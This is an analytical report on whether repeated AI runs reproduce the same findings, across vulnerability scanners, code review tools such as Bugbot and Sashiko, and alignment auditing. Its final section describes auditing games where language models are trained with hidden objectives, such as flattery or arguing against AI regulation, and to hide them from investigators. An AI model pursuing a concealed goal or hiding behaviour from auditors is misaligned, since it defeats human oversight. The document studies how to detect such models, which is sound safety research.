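A small part of the experiment gives evidence about whether recurring findings are true. The researchers used an old version of Pillow with 21 vulnerabilities that its maintainers have since disclosed and fixed. The scanner's rules missed 14 of these and a filter removed two more, so only five reached the model. Over ten runs, the model reported four of the five at least once, but a typical run reported one. If the runs averaged about one, the four had an average recurrence rate of roughly 25%, well below the 55% for all reported locations. These true findings seem to have recurred less often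 than the rest, but four are far too few to establish a rate.

GPT-5.5 gave much the same answers as the smaller GPT-5 mini. One run of GPT-5 mini covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported on the same spots, and two runs of GPT-5 mini overlapped by 79%. So, at least for these two models and these narrow questions, checking with GPT-5.5 was hardly more independent than rerunning GPT-5 mini, and using GPT-5.5 cost about $900. Other models disagreed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight locations, compared with 127 for GPT-5.5, which suggests that their thresholds for reporting a bug were very different.

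### Known vulnerabilities that models find again

HoF-Bench (July 2026), a benchmark by Simecek and colleagues at the company AISLE, consists of 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI analyser found in eight widely used software projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Each has a CVE number, the identifier for a publicly disclosed vulnerability. Ten small or inexpensive models scanned the vulnerable files four times with a generated briefing about the code and four times without. Another model judged the reports and accepted a match only if the code path, root cause, conditions for an attack and consequences were the same as in the public record.

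At least one of the four passes found the vulnerability in 1,007 of the 1,900 combinations of a model, a vulnerability and a briefing setting. In 62% of those 1,007, at least one other pass missed it, so a filter that required all four passes to agree would have thrown out about 620 correct detections and kept about 380.

A filter that required only three of the four passes to agree would also have discarded many successes. An average pass found 68% of what the four passes found together. If that average holds across all the successful combinations, the detections that weren't unanimous appeared in about two passes out of four, and at least a third of all the successes appeared in no more than two.

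The scans also repeated judgements in a review stage. A model reviewed each finding three times in sequence and could see the earlier reviews. An arbiter then decided from the code, without counting the reviewers' votes. The researchers had stored every review, so they could calculate that making the first review final would have produced 974 successes instead of 1,007, about 3% fewer. The full process rejected 645 findings that shallower review would have kept, including 70 that described the vulnerability correctly. It more than made up for this loss by keeping correct findings that the first reviewer had rejected.

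By comparison, going from one pass to four added between 12 and 20 vulnerabilities per model. A new scan can add findings that the previous one did not include, whereas another review can only keep or remove findings already on the list.

Using different models helped a little more than running one model repeatedly. Four passes by GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model in the test, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, while one pass from each of the four leading models would find 68 on average. Twelve passes split across three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, about half the $128 cost of Luna's four passes.

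A vote among the same models would have discarded many of these findings. In four passes with the briefing, the ten models together found 84 of the vulnerabilities, but only 21 were found by all ten. Most of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, and nine of the 11 that no model found were in C. Agreement between models therefore partly reflects the language of the code. JavaScript and PHP flaws are often visible within a single file, while the C flaws tend to depend on what happens across many function calls.

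HoF-Bench probably overstates how often models find real flaws again. An AI system had already found every vulnerability in it at least once, and the scanner received the right files. The disclosures were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Simecek, Cadek and Buran, 2026), used 50 CVEs chosen because detection varied from run to run. Fifty models scanned for each one ten times. The best model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 per run. To have at least an 80% chance of finding 45, a user would have to spend $41 on repeated scans with that model, but less than $1 on scans with a mixture of cheap models.

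This is probably because different models tend to miss different flaws. If a strong model has a 5% chance per run of detecting a certain flaw, it needs 45 runs to reach a 90% chance of finding it. A cheap model that detects the same flaw half the time needs only four. The researchers fitted a beta-binomial model with a concentration parameter of about 6.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.13 between runs that model strength and vulnerability difficulty don't explain. They chose vulnerabilities that models detected in some runs but not others, so the study can't show how common such inconsistency is. But it does show that, for such flaws, an empty report from one run is weak evidence that the code is safe.

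### Models that miss a flaw every time

A model can get a high consistency score by repeatedly missing a vulnerability. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had six models scan four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. They ran each scan three times with each of five prompts, which produced 360 reports. They called a result consistent if all three runs found the vulnerability or all three missed it.

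Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, giving the same result every time for 19 of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. We can work out from its detection rates that it missed the vulnerability every time in ten of those 19 combinations and found it every time in the other nine. GPT-5.4 was consistent in 85% of combinations, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 in 75%, and two Qwen models in 50%. Claude had the highest detection rate, at 63%, compared with Gemini's 48%.

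Totals can also make a model look more repeatable than it is. Qwen 3.5 found the known vulnerability in seven of 20 scans in each of the three rounds, but its answer changed between rounds in half of the combinations.

No model found the vulnerability in the fourth plugin, Responsive Lightbox, in any of 90 scans. The plugin makes a visitor's comment safe by escaping special characters, but a later step rearranges the escaped text and lets an attack through. The models' logs showed that those that examined this code saw the escaping and concluded that an attack was impossible. This is a systematic error of omission. Repeated scans with six models, some of them from different companies, agreed that there was nothing to report, and they were all wrong. (The flaw also requires the site's owner to switch on an option, and some models may have assumed that it was off.)

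Detection rates were generally higher when the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for. The 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings, but the researchers checked only for the four known vulnerabilities, so the study can't show whether recurrence distinguishes true findings from false ones.

### How often confirmed findings recur

Galea Curmi and Wilde come closer to the needed measurement because they confirmed previously undisclosed findings. They ran each of 24 configurations of models and tools twice on one production codebase. A finding counted as a confirmed security flaw only after another model reviewed it and a test reproduced it. The table shows how many confirmed flaws each run reported for some of the configurations. The last row totals all 24, so it counts a flaw once for each configuration that found it.

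| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both runs | Share found in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 17% |
| All 24 configurations | 1,661 | 1,691 | 1,132 | 49% |

A user who kept only the findings that both runs reported would have lost about half of the real flaws. Gemma's findings were the most repeatable, but it found very few flaws, presumably because it reported mainly obvious problems. GLM-5.3 found more than five times as many per run, and about half of the flaws it found appeared in only one of its two runs.

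Since 51% of the true findings appeared in both runs, keeping only findings that appeared in both would raise precision only if fewer than 51% of the false findings did so too. Galea Curmi and Wilde report the share of each model's findings that failed confirmation, which ranged from 5.5% to 34.5% for security flaws, but not how often the unconfirmed findings recurred.

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, provide some evidence on the precision of one-off findings. Their system scans root-of-trust firmware, the code that lets a chip check that everything it loads afterwards is genuine. One agent examines each file, a sceptical agent tries to reject the resulting findings, and another writes tests that try to trigger the remaining ones. The researchers ran the system five times with Gemini 3.8 Flash on firmware for Caliptra, a component of data-centre chips. The runs reported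 25 distinct issues:

| Runs that reported the issue | Issues |
|---|---|
| all five | 3 |
| three or four | 1 |
| two | 5 |
| one | 16 |

Caliptra's maintainers labelled all 24 findings from three of these runs without knowing which system had produced them. After the researchers settled the disputed cases, all 24 counted as real security bugs. The findings covered 16 distinct issues, so at least eight issues must have appeared in only one run. (If eight issues were found twice each, the other eight were found once.) A filter that dropped findings that appeared in only one run would have removed at least half of the real issues and no false ones.

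The labels are unreliable, though. When more than one maintainer labelled a finding in the larger study, they agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They differed mainly over whether a missing safeguard counts as a security bug if nobody can exploit it on its own. Leaving out every disputed finding reduces the count to 18, all still real. The rule for matching issues between runs was also approximate. It merged findings in the same file within ten lines of each other, so if two runs reported the same bug further apart than that, it could have been counted as two one-off issues.

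Before any maintainer saw the findings, the sceptical agent had also rejected about 71% of those that reached it. Once a check has removed nearly all the false findings, recurrence can't improve precision much, even if it might have done so on the unfiltered list. The maintainers didn't label the rejected findings, so the study doesn't show whether those recurred less often.

An older experiment found reports that changed from run to run, both where reports were likely to be true and where they were likely to be false. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), researchers at the security company Semgrep had the two coding agents scan 11 large Python applications and checked all 445 findings by hand. Only 14% of the findings from Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4) and 18% of those from Codex (using o4-mini) were real vulnerabilities.

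The researchers then ran one scan three times on each of three applications, looking for insecure direct object references, which let users reach other people's records by changing an identifier in a request. In one application, the three runs reported 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. All ten of Claude's reports of this type in that application had been correct in the main experiment. The findings also changed with every run in another application, where none of Claude's seven reports had been correct. Semgrep didn't publish verdicts on the repeated runs, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to think that the findings in the second application were less stable because they were false.

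Semgrep suspects that the variation comes from the amount of code. An agent that reads a large application has to summarise what it has seen to stay within its memory limit, and each summary can omit a function name or file path that mattered. This can't explain the Pillow results, where the model received small batches, so there is probably more than one cause.

### Votes among agents with different instructions

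Some tools take votes among agents with different jobs. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) tested four such agents, which examine code for security, correctness, performance and style. The test set contained 100 samples of vulnerable Python code and 102 samples of fixed code. Including fixed code allowed the study to measure false alarms as well as detections, which most of the studies above could not do.

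Rajan compared two ways of combining the verdicts. The union rule flags the code if either the security agent or the correctness agent gives a warning. The weighted vote multiplies the severity of each agent's verdict by its confidence and a fixed weight, then adds up the results. The weights are 0.45 for security, 0.35 for correctness, 0.15 for performance and 0.05 for style.

| Rule | Vulnerable samples flagged | Fixed samples flagged | Likelihood ratio |
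|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 82.7% | 85.0% | 0.97 |
| Weighted vote | 37.7% | 35.3% | 1.07 |

The weighted vote cut false alarms by more than half, but it cut correct detections by almost as much. With about a hundred samples in each group, neither rule's likelihood ratio differs measurably from 1, so a warning under either rule was practically no evidence that the code was vulnerable. The union rule's precision of 48.8% was about the same as the share of vulnerable samples in the test set.

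Rajan attributes the false alarms to the similarity of the samples. A vulnerable function and its fixed version may differ by a single call that validates the input, and the system reacted to the dangerous operation that both contain. This is a systematic error, so a vote can't remove it. The test is harder than an ordinary scan, where most safe code doesn't look like a newly fixed vulnerability, but it checks whether a tool can recognise a vulnerability rather than just the kind of code that often has one.

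The results are less relevant to rerunning one agent, because repeated runs of the same scan all look for the same flaws. In MultiVer, the style agent may report nothing about a database flaw because looking for such flaws isn't its job, but the weighted vote still counts the missing report against the finding. A flaw that only the security agent recognises can never score more than 0.45 out of 1. The weighted vote's low detection rate is therefore partly a result of dividing up the work.

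Different instructions broadened the search. The security agent alone flagged 65.7% of the vulnerable samples, while the union flagged 82.7%. MultiVer's security agent also calls its model three times and takes the majority verdict. Every version in the comparison used this vote, so the experiment didn't test whether it helped.

### Precision at each recurrence count

The most useful measurement would be the share of findings that were true at each recurrence count (one run, two runs and so on), as judged by people or tests that didn't rely on recurrence. No published study appears to report this for repeated scans of code. *Mjolnir* comes closest, but its findings had already passed a strict review, and the maintainers judged none of the ones they labelled to be false.

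Combining two separate studies gives only a rough likelihood ratio for unanimous findings. In HoF-Bench, 38% of the true detections were unanimous, and in Snyk VulnBench JS, 14% of the unmatched findings were, which gives a ratio of about 2.8. The ratio could easily be much higher or lower in a real scan, because the two studies used different models, code, numbers of runs and matching rules, and some of Snyk's unmatched findings are probably true.

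Researchers could measure directly whether repeated findings are more likely to be real, without an enormous budget. They could scan a program ten times, group all the findings using a single matching rule and sample findings at each recurrence count. Checkers who didn't know the counts would then try to trigger each flaw. For Pillow, they could start with the 56 locations flagged in every scan and the 55 flagged in only one. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the share of real flaws in each group would be about 13 percentage points, or more if findings from the same batch tend to be right or wrong together. That is precise enough to detect a large difference between the groups.

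Galea Curmi and Wilde may already have the data for a smaller version. They reviewed 1,091 distinct findings, judged 243 false, and linked individual reports to these findings. From those links they could calculate how often each configuration repeated a false finding in its second run. Two runs are too few to distinguish a finding that recurs half the time from one that nearly always does, but comparing the repeat rates of true and false findings would show whether the false ones recur less often.

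Newer models have replaced many of those used in these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which Semgrep tested, are several generations old. Snyk, Neef and colleagues, and Rajan used Claude models from versions 4.5 to 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced, and GPT-5 mini was a small model even at the time of the Pillow scans. HoF-Bench deliberately excluded the largest models. Precision has probably improved since the older tests, so Semgrep's rates of 14% and 18% are probably not typical of current tools. There is less reason to think that findings have become stable across runs. Only 46% of the confirmed flaws found in the two runs of Claude Opus 5 appeared in both, and most of the issues that Gemini 3.8 Flash reported in the *Mjolnir* experiment, published in November 2026, appeared in just one run of five.

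## Code review benchmarks and tools in use

Everyday AI code review deals with one change at a time, whereas security scans often cover a whole program. A developer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, and a tool comments on it within minutes. The developer is waiting to merge and has to read every comment, so toolmakers have good reason to drop doubtful findings, and one widely used tool did so by counting votes.

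### Bugbot's vote among eight passes

Bugbot is made by Cursor, a company best known for its AI code editor. Kaplan, in *Building a better Bugbot*, describes how it reviewed a pull request when it launched in July 2025:

1. Eight passes ran in parallel, each reading the changed code in a different random order.
2. The software grouped similar bugs.
3. It dropped bugs that only one pass had found.
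4. It merged each group into one description.
5. It removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings.
6. A validator model looked for false positives among the rest.
7. The software removed bugs that it had already posted after an earlier review.

Kaplan calls the third step majority voting, but a bug found by two passes out of eight would survive it as described. That is a lenient rule compared with the three-out-of-five filter in the earlier calculations:

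| Chance that one pass reports the claim | Passes a 2-of-8 filter | Passes a 3-of-5 filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 5% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1% | under 0.01% |

In the example with 200 true claims that each appear in 60% of runs and 800 false ones that each appear in 20%, the lenient filter would keep nearly all the true claims but also about 400 false ones, so its precision would be 33% instead of 75%. It reliably removes only claims that the model makes very rarely, which may be why a validator was applied afterwards.

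Kaplan counts the vote among the most effective early improvements, but the evidence at that stage was informal. Cursor tried different configurations, polled its engineers and adopted whatever seemed to produce fewer false positives. Kaplan gives no figures comparing Bugbot with and without the vote.

Cursor later introduced the *resolution rate*, the share of Bugbot's reported bugs that developers fix before merging a pull request. At merge time, a model judges which bugs the developer has fixed in the final code. Across 40 major experiments between July 2025 and January 2026, the rate rose from 52% to over 70%, and the average number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The number of reported bugs that developers fixed therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 per review, while the number they left unfixed stayed at about 0.2.

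We can't tell from these figures what the vote contributed, because the first version already had it and the experiments also changed the models, prompts, validators and much else. The resolution rate also excludes any bug that the filter removed, since the developer never saw it. According to Kaplan, the largest gains came in autumn 2025, when Cursor replaced the fixed sequence of passes with an agent that decides where to look. The old version had needed prompts that restrained it, but the agent was too cautious, so Cursor told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and to report a possible problem when in doubt. A good reviewer evidently doesn't need a vote among fixed passes, although newer models may account for some of the improvement.

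### Why each rerun finds something new

Bugbot's users have complained more about findings that appear only in later runs than about false findings. Alvin, in *Re-run inconsistency with BugBot, any update?*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes a trial of several weeks in which some changes needed 19 to 30 runs. The developers trusted what Bugbot reported, but a run that found nothing was not "a stable signal", so they couldn't base a review policy on it. Steele, in *BugBot Not Finding All Bugs First Pass*, describes another team that went back and forth five or six times before a pull request was clean, which took all day.

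The developers changed the code between runs, and a fix can introduce a new bug. But the complaint in *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass* is about bugs that were in the original code all along. Cursor's staff acknowledged the problem and, in their reply to Alvin, attributed it mostly to the randomness of language models. Smale, Volkov and Zhao confirm in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* that Bugbot by default reviews the whole pull request again after every change, and can then flag code it had previously approved. Their remedy is a setting that restricts later reviews to new changes. This stops the stream of comments, but later reviews won't catch old bugs that the first one missed.

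A review that reports no problems is weak evidence that there are none. If a pull request contains 20 problems and each review has a 5% chance of reporting each one, 36% of reviews will report nothing (0.95²⁰). Voting within each review makes late findings more common, because a bug must appear in more than one pass to be reported. A bug that each pass finds 5% of the time has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of eight passes, but only a 6% chance of appearing in at least two. With voting, it would take an average of 17 reviews for the developer to see the bug, instead of three. However, Alvin's trial came after Cursor had switched to the agent, so the original vote can't explain that case.

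Forum posts come from people with a complaint, but the benchmark *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows similar instability. It contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had requested substantive changes in half of them, and these roughly 950 requests form the reference set. The other half are "clean", so any comment on them counts as false.

The reference set was itself built partly through repetition. A model read each discussion three times to extract the requested changes, and the researchers kept only pull requests on which all three readings agreed. Graduate students then checked a sample by hand. Requiring agreement probably removed requests that were hard to interpret, so the benchmark's requests may be somewhat clearer than those in real reviews.

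When one model reviewed the pull requests five times, it found only 27 of the requested changes all five times. Most models in the benchmark found 130 to 340 in a single run, so the 27 were probably about a fifth or less of a run's correct findings. That is much lower than the 85% Snyk measured for textbook security flaws. Zeng and colleagues suggest that some of the variation comes from matters of taste on which human reviewers also differ, such as whether a different implementation would be better.

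Their results also suggest that a review tends to stop after a few comments, however many problems remain. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tool PR-Review found 38% of the requested changes in pull requests with one such change, 24% in those with two and 12% in those with four. That is about 0.4 to 0.5 correct findings per pull request in all three cases. A developer who fixes the reported problem and asks for another review may well get one that the first review left out.

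### Merging reports instead of counting votes

Zeng and colleagues used the variation between runs to find more problems. Their method, Multi-Review, runs a reviewer *n* times, joins the *n* reports and prompts a model to write one better report that keeps the valid points and discards the mistaken ones. The model can keep a finding that appears in only one report if it judges its argument sound.

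They measured the result with *F1*, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With ten reports, the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 15.25% to 21.91%, and its recall from 13.91% to 30.44%. Rearranging the formula gives the precision of the merged report:

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 21.91 × 30.44 / (60.88 − 21.91) ≈ 17.1%

A single report had a precision of 16.88%, so merging barely changed it. We can convert the percentages into approximate counts for the whole benchmark:

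| | One report | Ten reports, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Requested changes found | 132 | 289 |
| Other comments | 650 | 1,400 |
| Precision | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Recall | 13.9% | 30.4% |

The whole gain came from coverage, and a developer would have had to read twice as many comments to get it. Still, the merging model reduced the roughly 7,800 comments that ten separate reports would contain to about 1,700 without losing precision. Because both versions of Multi-Review used a model to merge findings, the experiment can't show how many of the 6,100 removed comments were duplicates, or whether a vote would have chosen better.

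Most of the benefit came from the first five reports. Five merged reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher than one report from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about 63% of the cost. Merging five reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest F1, 23.84%.

These precision figures are low partly because the models are old, and partly because a comment counts as false if no human reviewer made the same request. But many of the comments really were bad. The researchers read 100 of PR-Review's false reports of functional problems and attributed 48% to a failure to consider the surrounding code. For example, it flagged a possible failure on the wrong type of data, although the same change guaranteed the right type. They attributed another 13% to a failure to account for a project's conventions, such as the standard way of testing for truth in the mathematics library SymPy, which it flagged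 as a problem.

A vote might remove the first error, since a model may notice the guarantee in some runs, but the objection to SymPy's convention is probably a systematic error that would recur across runs.

### More passes and more noise

The code review company Kodus tested repeated passes in its own product, using 136 known bugs from five repositories. *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* reports that the normal configuration found 72 of the bugs and produced 170 false positives. A "heavy" configuration, which ran the bug-finding step several times and kept every finding from each run, found 84 of the bugs and produced 328 false positives.

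Precision fell from 30% to 20%, and only 12 of the 170 additional findings (7%) were known bugs. Even the gain of 12 is uncertain, because the number of bugs found could differ by about six between runs of the same configuration. Kodus had a commercial interest in a better result, which makes its account of a failed experiment more credible, but this is still one company's test on one small set of bugs.

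Kodus also tried voting among checkers rather than among bug-finding passes. Several models tried to refute each finding, and the majority decided whether to keep it. The vote kept 52 of 83 true findings (63%) and 159 of 294 false ones (54%), a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

The more relevant experiment would have tested whether findings that appeared in two of the three passes were true more often than findings that appeared in only one. Kodus couldn't do this because the heavy configuration had merged the findings without recording which pass each came from, though keeping that record would have taken almost no extra work.

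Many of the missed bugs would probably have gone undetected in any number of passes. In one case, the reviewer traced a user-supplied web address to a Ruby function that can open network connections, and discussed nearby security risks. It didn't report the flaw because it never identified that the function could contact a server. The model found other bugs, but those findings weren't posted as comments. Kodus recovered 11 correct findings in one evaluation just by fixing the code that attaches comments to changed lines. An ordinary software fault can therefore lower a recurrence rate calculated from posted comments.

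### Fewer choices for the agent

A developer can also make reviews vary less by taking decisions away from the agent, the approach that Noumi and colleagues prefer. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, describe a tool from Alibaba that does this in three places:

- Fixed rules choose which files to review and what to check in each, and a separate agent reviews each file.
- The agents have six tools with limits on their output, such as 500 lines per file read, instead of a general command line.
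- A final filter sees only the changed code and removes comments that this code directly contradicts. It can't add comments.

The first rule deals with findings that are rare because most runs never open the right file. But it can also turn an occasional miss into a permanent one. By default, the tool skips generated code, test data and files with very large changes, so every run will miss any flaw in them.

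Li and colleagues tested the tool on 200 pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. With Claude Opus 4.6, it made 889 comments, of which 301 matched verified ones, giving 34% precision and 20% recall. Claude Code's built-in review with the same model made 5,980 comments, of which 435 matched, giving 7% precision and 29% recall. Li and colleagues' tool, the more constrained of the two, also used about a fifteenth as many tokens, so many repeated runs would fit within the same token budget.

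The evaluation measured accuracy and cost, but not how often findings recurred. Taking choices away from the agent probably made its reports more stable, and the fixed choice of files guarantees some of that stability. But the improvement in precision isn't evidence of greater stability, because the final filter could have raised precision without making the agents more consistent.

### Reviews of Linux kernel patches

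The Linux kernel offers a large public record of AI review because its developers discuss proposed changes, called patches, on open mailing lists. Gushchin announced the AI reviewer Sashiko in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (March 2026). The open-source tool examines every patch sent to the main list. In a test with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,000 recent changes known to have introduced bugs, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed.

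Sashiko reviews each patch from seven angles, including memory management, locking, security and hardware. In *Re: Stop false review statements*, Gushchin explained that once a current model has spotted a memory leak, it tends to overlook other kinds of problem, such as locking errors. This fits the SWR-Bench result of about half a correct finding per pull request. Gushchin added that running the same review several times and combining the results also improves quality "meaningfully", but gave no figures. An average review already uses 3.5 million tokens per patch.

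According to the documentation for the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, its later stages merge duplicate concerns and compare the rest with those that some stage dismissed. They keep a concern if a check of the code supports it, and don't count votes. A vote among the seven review angles would make little sense because, as in MultiVer, each covers different problems.

Estimates of Sashiko's precision vary widely. Its documentation puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, judged the comments on one of his patch series to be about half noise, but said they had still led to fixes for a number of bugs. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) recounts a later dispute in which another maintainer, Andrew Morton, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes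 objected that this counted reviews, not comments. The rate per review can be much higher than the rate per comment. If every review had two comments and each were right 37% of the time, independently of the other, 60% of reviews would contain at least one correct comment.

The same analysis comes closest to measuring repetition in kernel reviews. It extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, and about 9% of them concerned older bugs in the code around a patch. If Sashiko reliably noticed these bugs, it might report the same one whenever somebody changed nearby code. But a comparison across 16 parts of the kernel found only one pair of findings similar enough to count as duplicates, and that pair came from two similar patches by the same author.

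This may mean that Sashiko finds older bugs only occasionally. It could also be that few of the patches, which were all different, touched the same faulty code, or that the comparison missed repeated bugs because it relied on similar wording. The 1,000 known bugs would make this easy to test directly. Reviewing each patch five times would show how many of the 53% Sashiko finds every time and how many it finds only in some reviews.

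### When a vote is worth its cost

The case for voting in code review depends on how many false reports readers will tolerate. In a discussion of Sashiko, pm215 (2026, *Everyone insane or what?*) recalls advice from the creators of Coverity, a conventional bug finder. They considered a false positive rate above 30% definitely bad, aimed for less than 20%, and, when they had to choose, preferred fewer false positives to finding more bugs. They reasoned that people who see a few silly reports first tend to dismiss the tool and then ignore the real bugs it finds. Another kernel developer replied that mistakes are more acceptable from a reviewer with a better understanding of the code, and that a false alarm sometimes reveals a place that needs an explanatory comment. That may be true of subtle mistakes, but someone still has to spend time working out that the report is wrong.

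Most of what a filter discards in code review also does little harm if missed. Before Zeng and colleagues removed trivial requests, fewer than 15% of the changes that human reviewers had asked for affected how the software behaves. The rest concerned matters such as documentation, style and structure. Some evidence also suggests that rarer findings matter less. Kodus found that its reviewer missed low-severity bugs more often than critical ones. In *Bugbot drip-feeds issues across rounds instead of surfacing all findings at once*, a Cursor employee told GJ_DW that issues found in later reviews are typically less critical. If rarer findings do matter less, a vote would lose fewer serious bugs than its overall recall suggests.

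Requiring agreement could still discard many real bugs. In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) analysed 18 reviews by one software team, each carried out by two to four different models. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 (56%) were found by only one model, so a rule requiring two models to agree would have discarded them. The study compared different models rather than repeated runs of one, and a Claude model that was among the reviewers also helped to draft the list of confirmed defects. But the figure is close to the roughly 50% of confirmed security flaws that Galea Curmi and Wilde found in only one of two runs.

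Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how long it takes to check a finding. In Kodus's test, the extra passes produced about 13 false positives for each additional bug. If a developer needs five minutes to dismiss a false positive, each additional bug takes a little over an hour of checking. That is worthwhile for a bug that would corrupt customers' data, but not for a misleading variable name. Kodus therefore left the heavy configuration off by default and later offered it as an option for users who want a deeper review.

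I therefore expect a lenient vote to be a sensible default for comments that interrupt a developer, as long as the tool keeps the discarded findings and doesn't present an empty review as evidence that the code is safe.

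## Agents that audit other AI models

An *alignment audit* investigates whether an AI model has hidden or unwanted tendencies. The behavior of the audited model, or *target*, varies from run to run, as the auditor's does. The target may flatter a user in one conversation and not in the next, whereas code under review stays the same across runs.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's tendencies, so researchers test auditors with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another tries to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh any number of times. Researchers can therefore measure how often the agents reach the right conclusion.

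### Two kinds of recurrence

An audit involves two rates: how often the target shows a behaviour, and how often independent investigations conclude that it has that behaviour. Only the second is a recurrence rate in the sense used so far.

Suppose a chatbot promotes a sponsor's product in 2% of conversations. An investigator that holds 50 conversations has a 64% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If it recognises the pattern in half of those cases, 32% of investigations will report it, and a filter that requires reports from at least three of five investigations will drop the finding about four times in five. Yet the behaviour is real and would affect 20,000 of every million conversations.

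Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from a frequent behaviour. One AuditBench model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Some agents received summaries that directly described this rising enthusiasm, but they mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The first rate also depends on what the auditor asks. Another AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic could have many conversations with it and see nothing unusual.

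### Anthropic's investigator agent

Anthropic described three auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The investigator agent can chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Anthropic tested it on the game that the human teams had played. In one run, the agent suspected from the internal activity that the target recommended bottled water too often, and a check confirmed it.

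Under realistic conditions, only 13% of single investigations found the hidden goal. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic added a second level:

1. Many copies of the investigator start from the same state and work in parallel.
2. An outer agent, which runs in a loop of its own, collects and combines their findings.
3. The combined investigation succeeds if it identifies the hidden goal.

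This raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the outer agent followed up the investigations' leads or counted how many investigations agreed, but a simple majority vote can't explain the gain. If each investigation has a 13% chance of being right, at least three out of five will be right less than 2% of the time.

As with exam answers, choosing the most common conclusion works only if the wrong ones differ from one another, and fixation makes that less likely. Suppose something conspicuous about the target leads 30% of investigators to decide that the hidden goal is flattery, while 13% find the real goal and the rest each name a different one. Flattery will then usually be the most common answer. But about five of every 40 investigations would report the real goal, and an outer agent that tested each candidate would need only one correct report.

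However, an outer agent that always picked a correct finding when there was one would have succeeded more than 42% of the time. The chance that at least one investigation is right is 43% among four independent investigations (1 − 0.87⁴) and 75% among ten. Since Anthropic ran many, the outer agent probably overlooked some correct findings. Both success rates may also be unrepresentative, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test.

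The breadth-first agent searches more widely, holding hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel to look for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours. Like the tools that merge code review reports, it doesn't require findings to recur. However, it produces many possibly concerning transcripts that a person has to read.

Anthropic's third agent builds tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so repeating the process would probably have produced bad tests for the same behaviours again.

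### How often AuditBench agents find the truth

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to 56 targets. They trained each target, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either example conversations or fictional documents about the behaviour. They then trained it not to confess, using one of two methods. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

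With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another model write the openings of many texts, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format.

These averages combine behaviours with very different results. In the table, Petri is an auditing tool from Anthropic whose transcripts the investigator could read. The first two rows of the table combine four targets each.

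| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | With an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Argues against AI regulation (one target) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (text completion) |

If the last row is accurate, a filter that requires three reports in five runs would keep the true finding 0.2% of the time with chat alone and 99.8% of the time with text completion. The target and its flaw are the same in both cases, so a low recurrence rate may show only that the investigator has the wrong tool.

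The targets' training also affected how often agents succeeded. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of targets and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues point out in their summary that an agent can't identify a behaviour it never observes, which is why chat often fails on behaviours that need a particular context.

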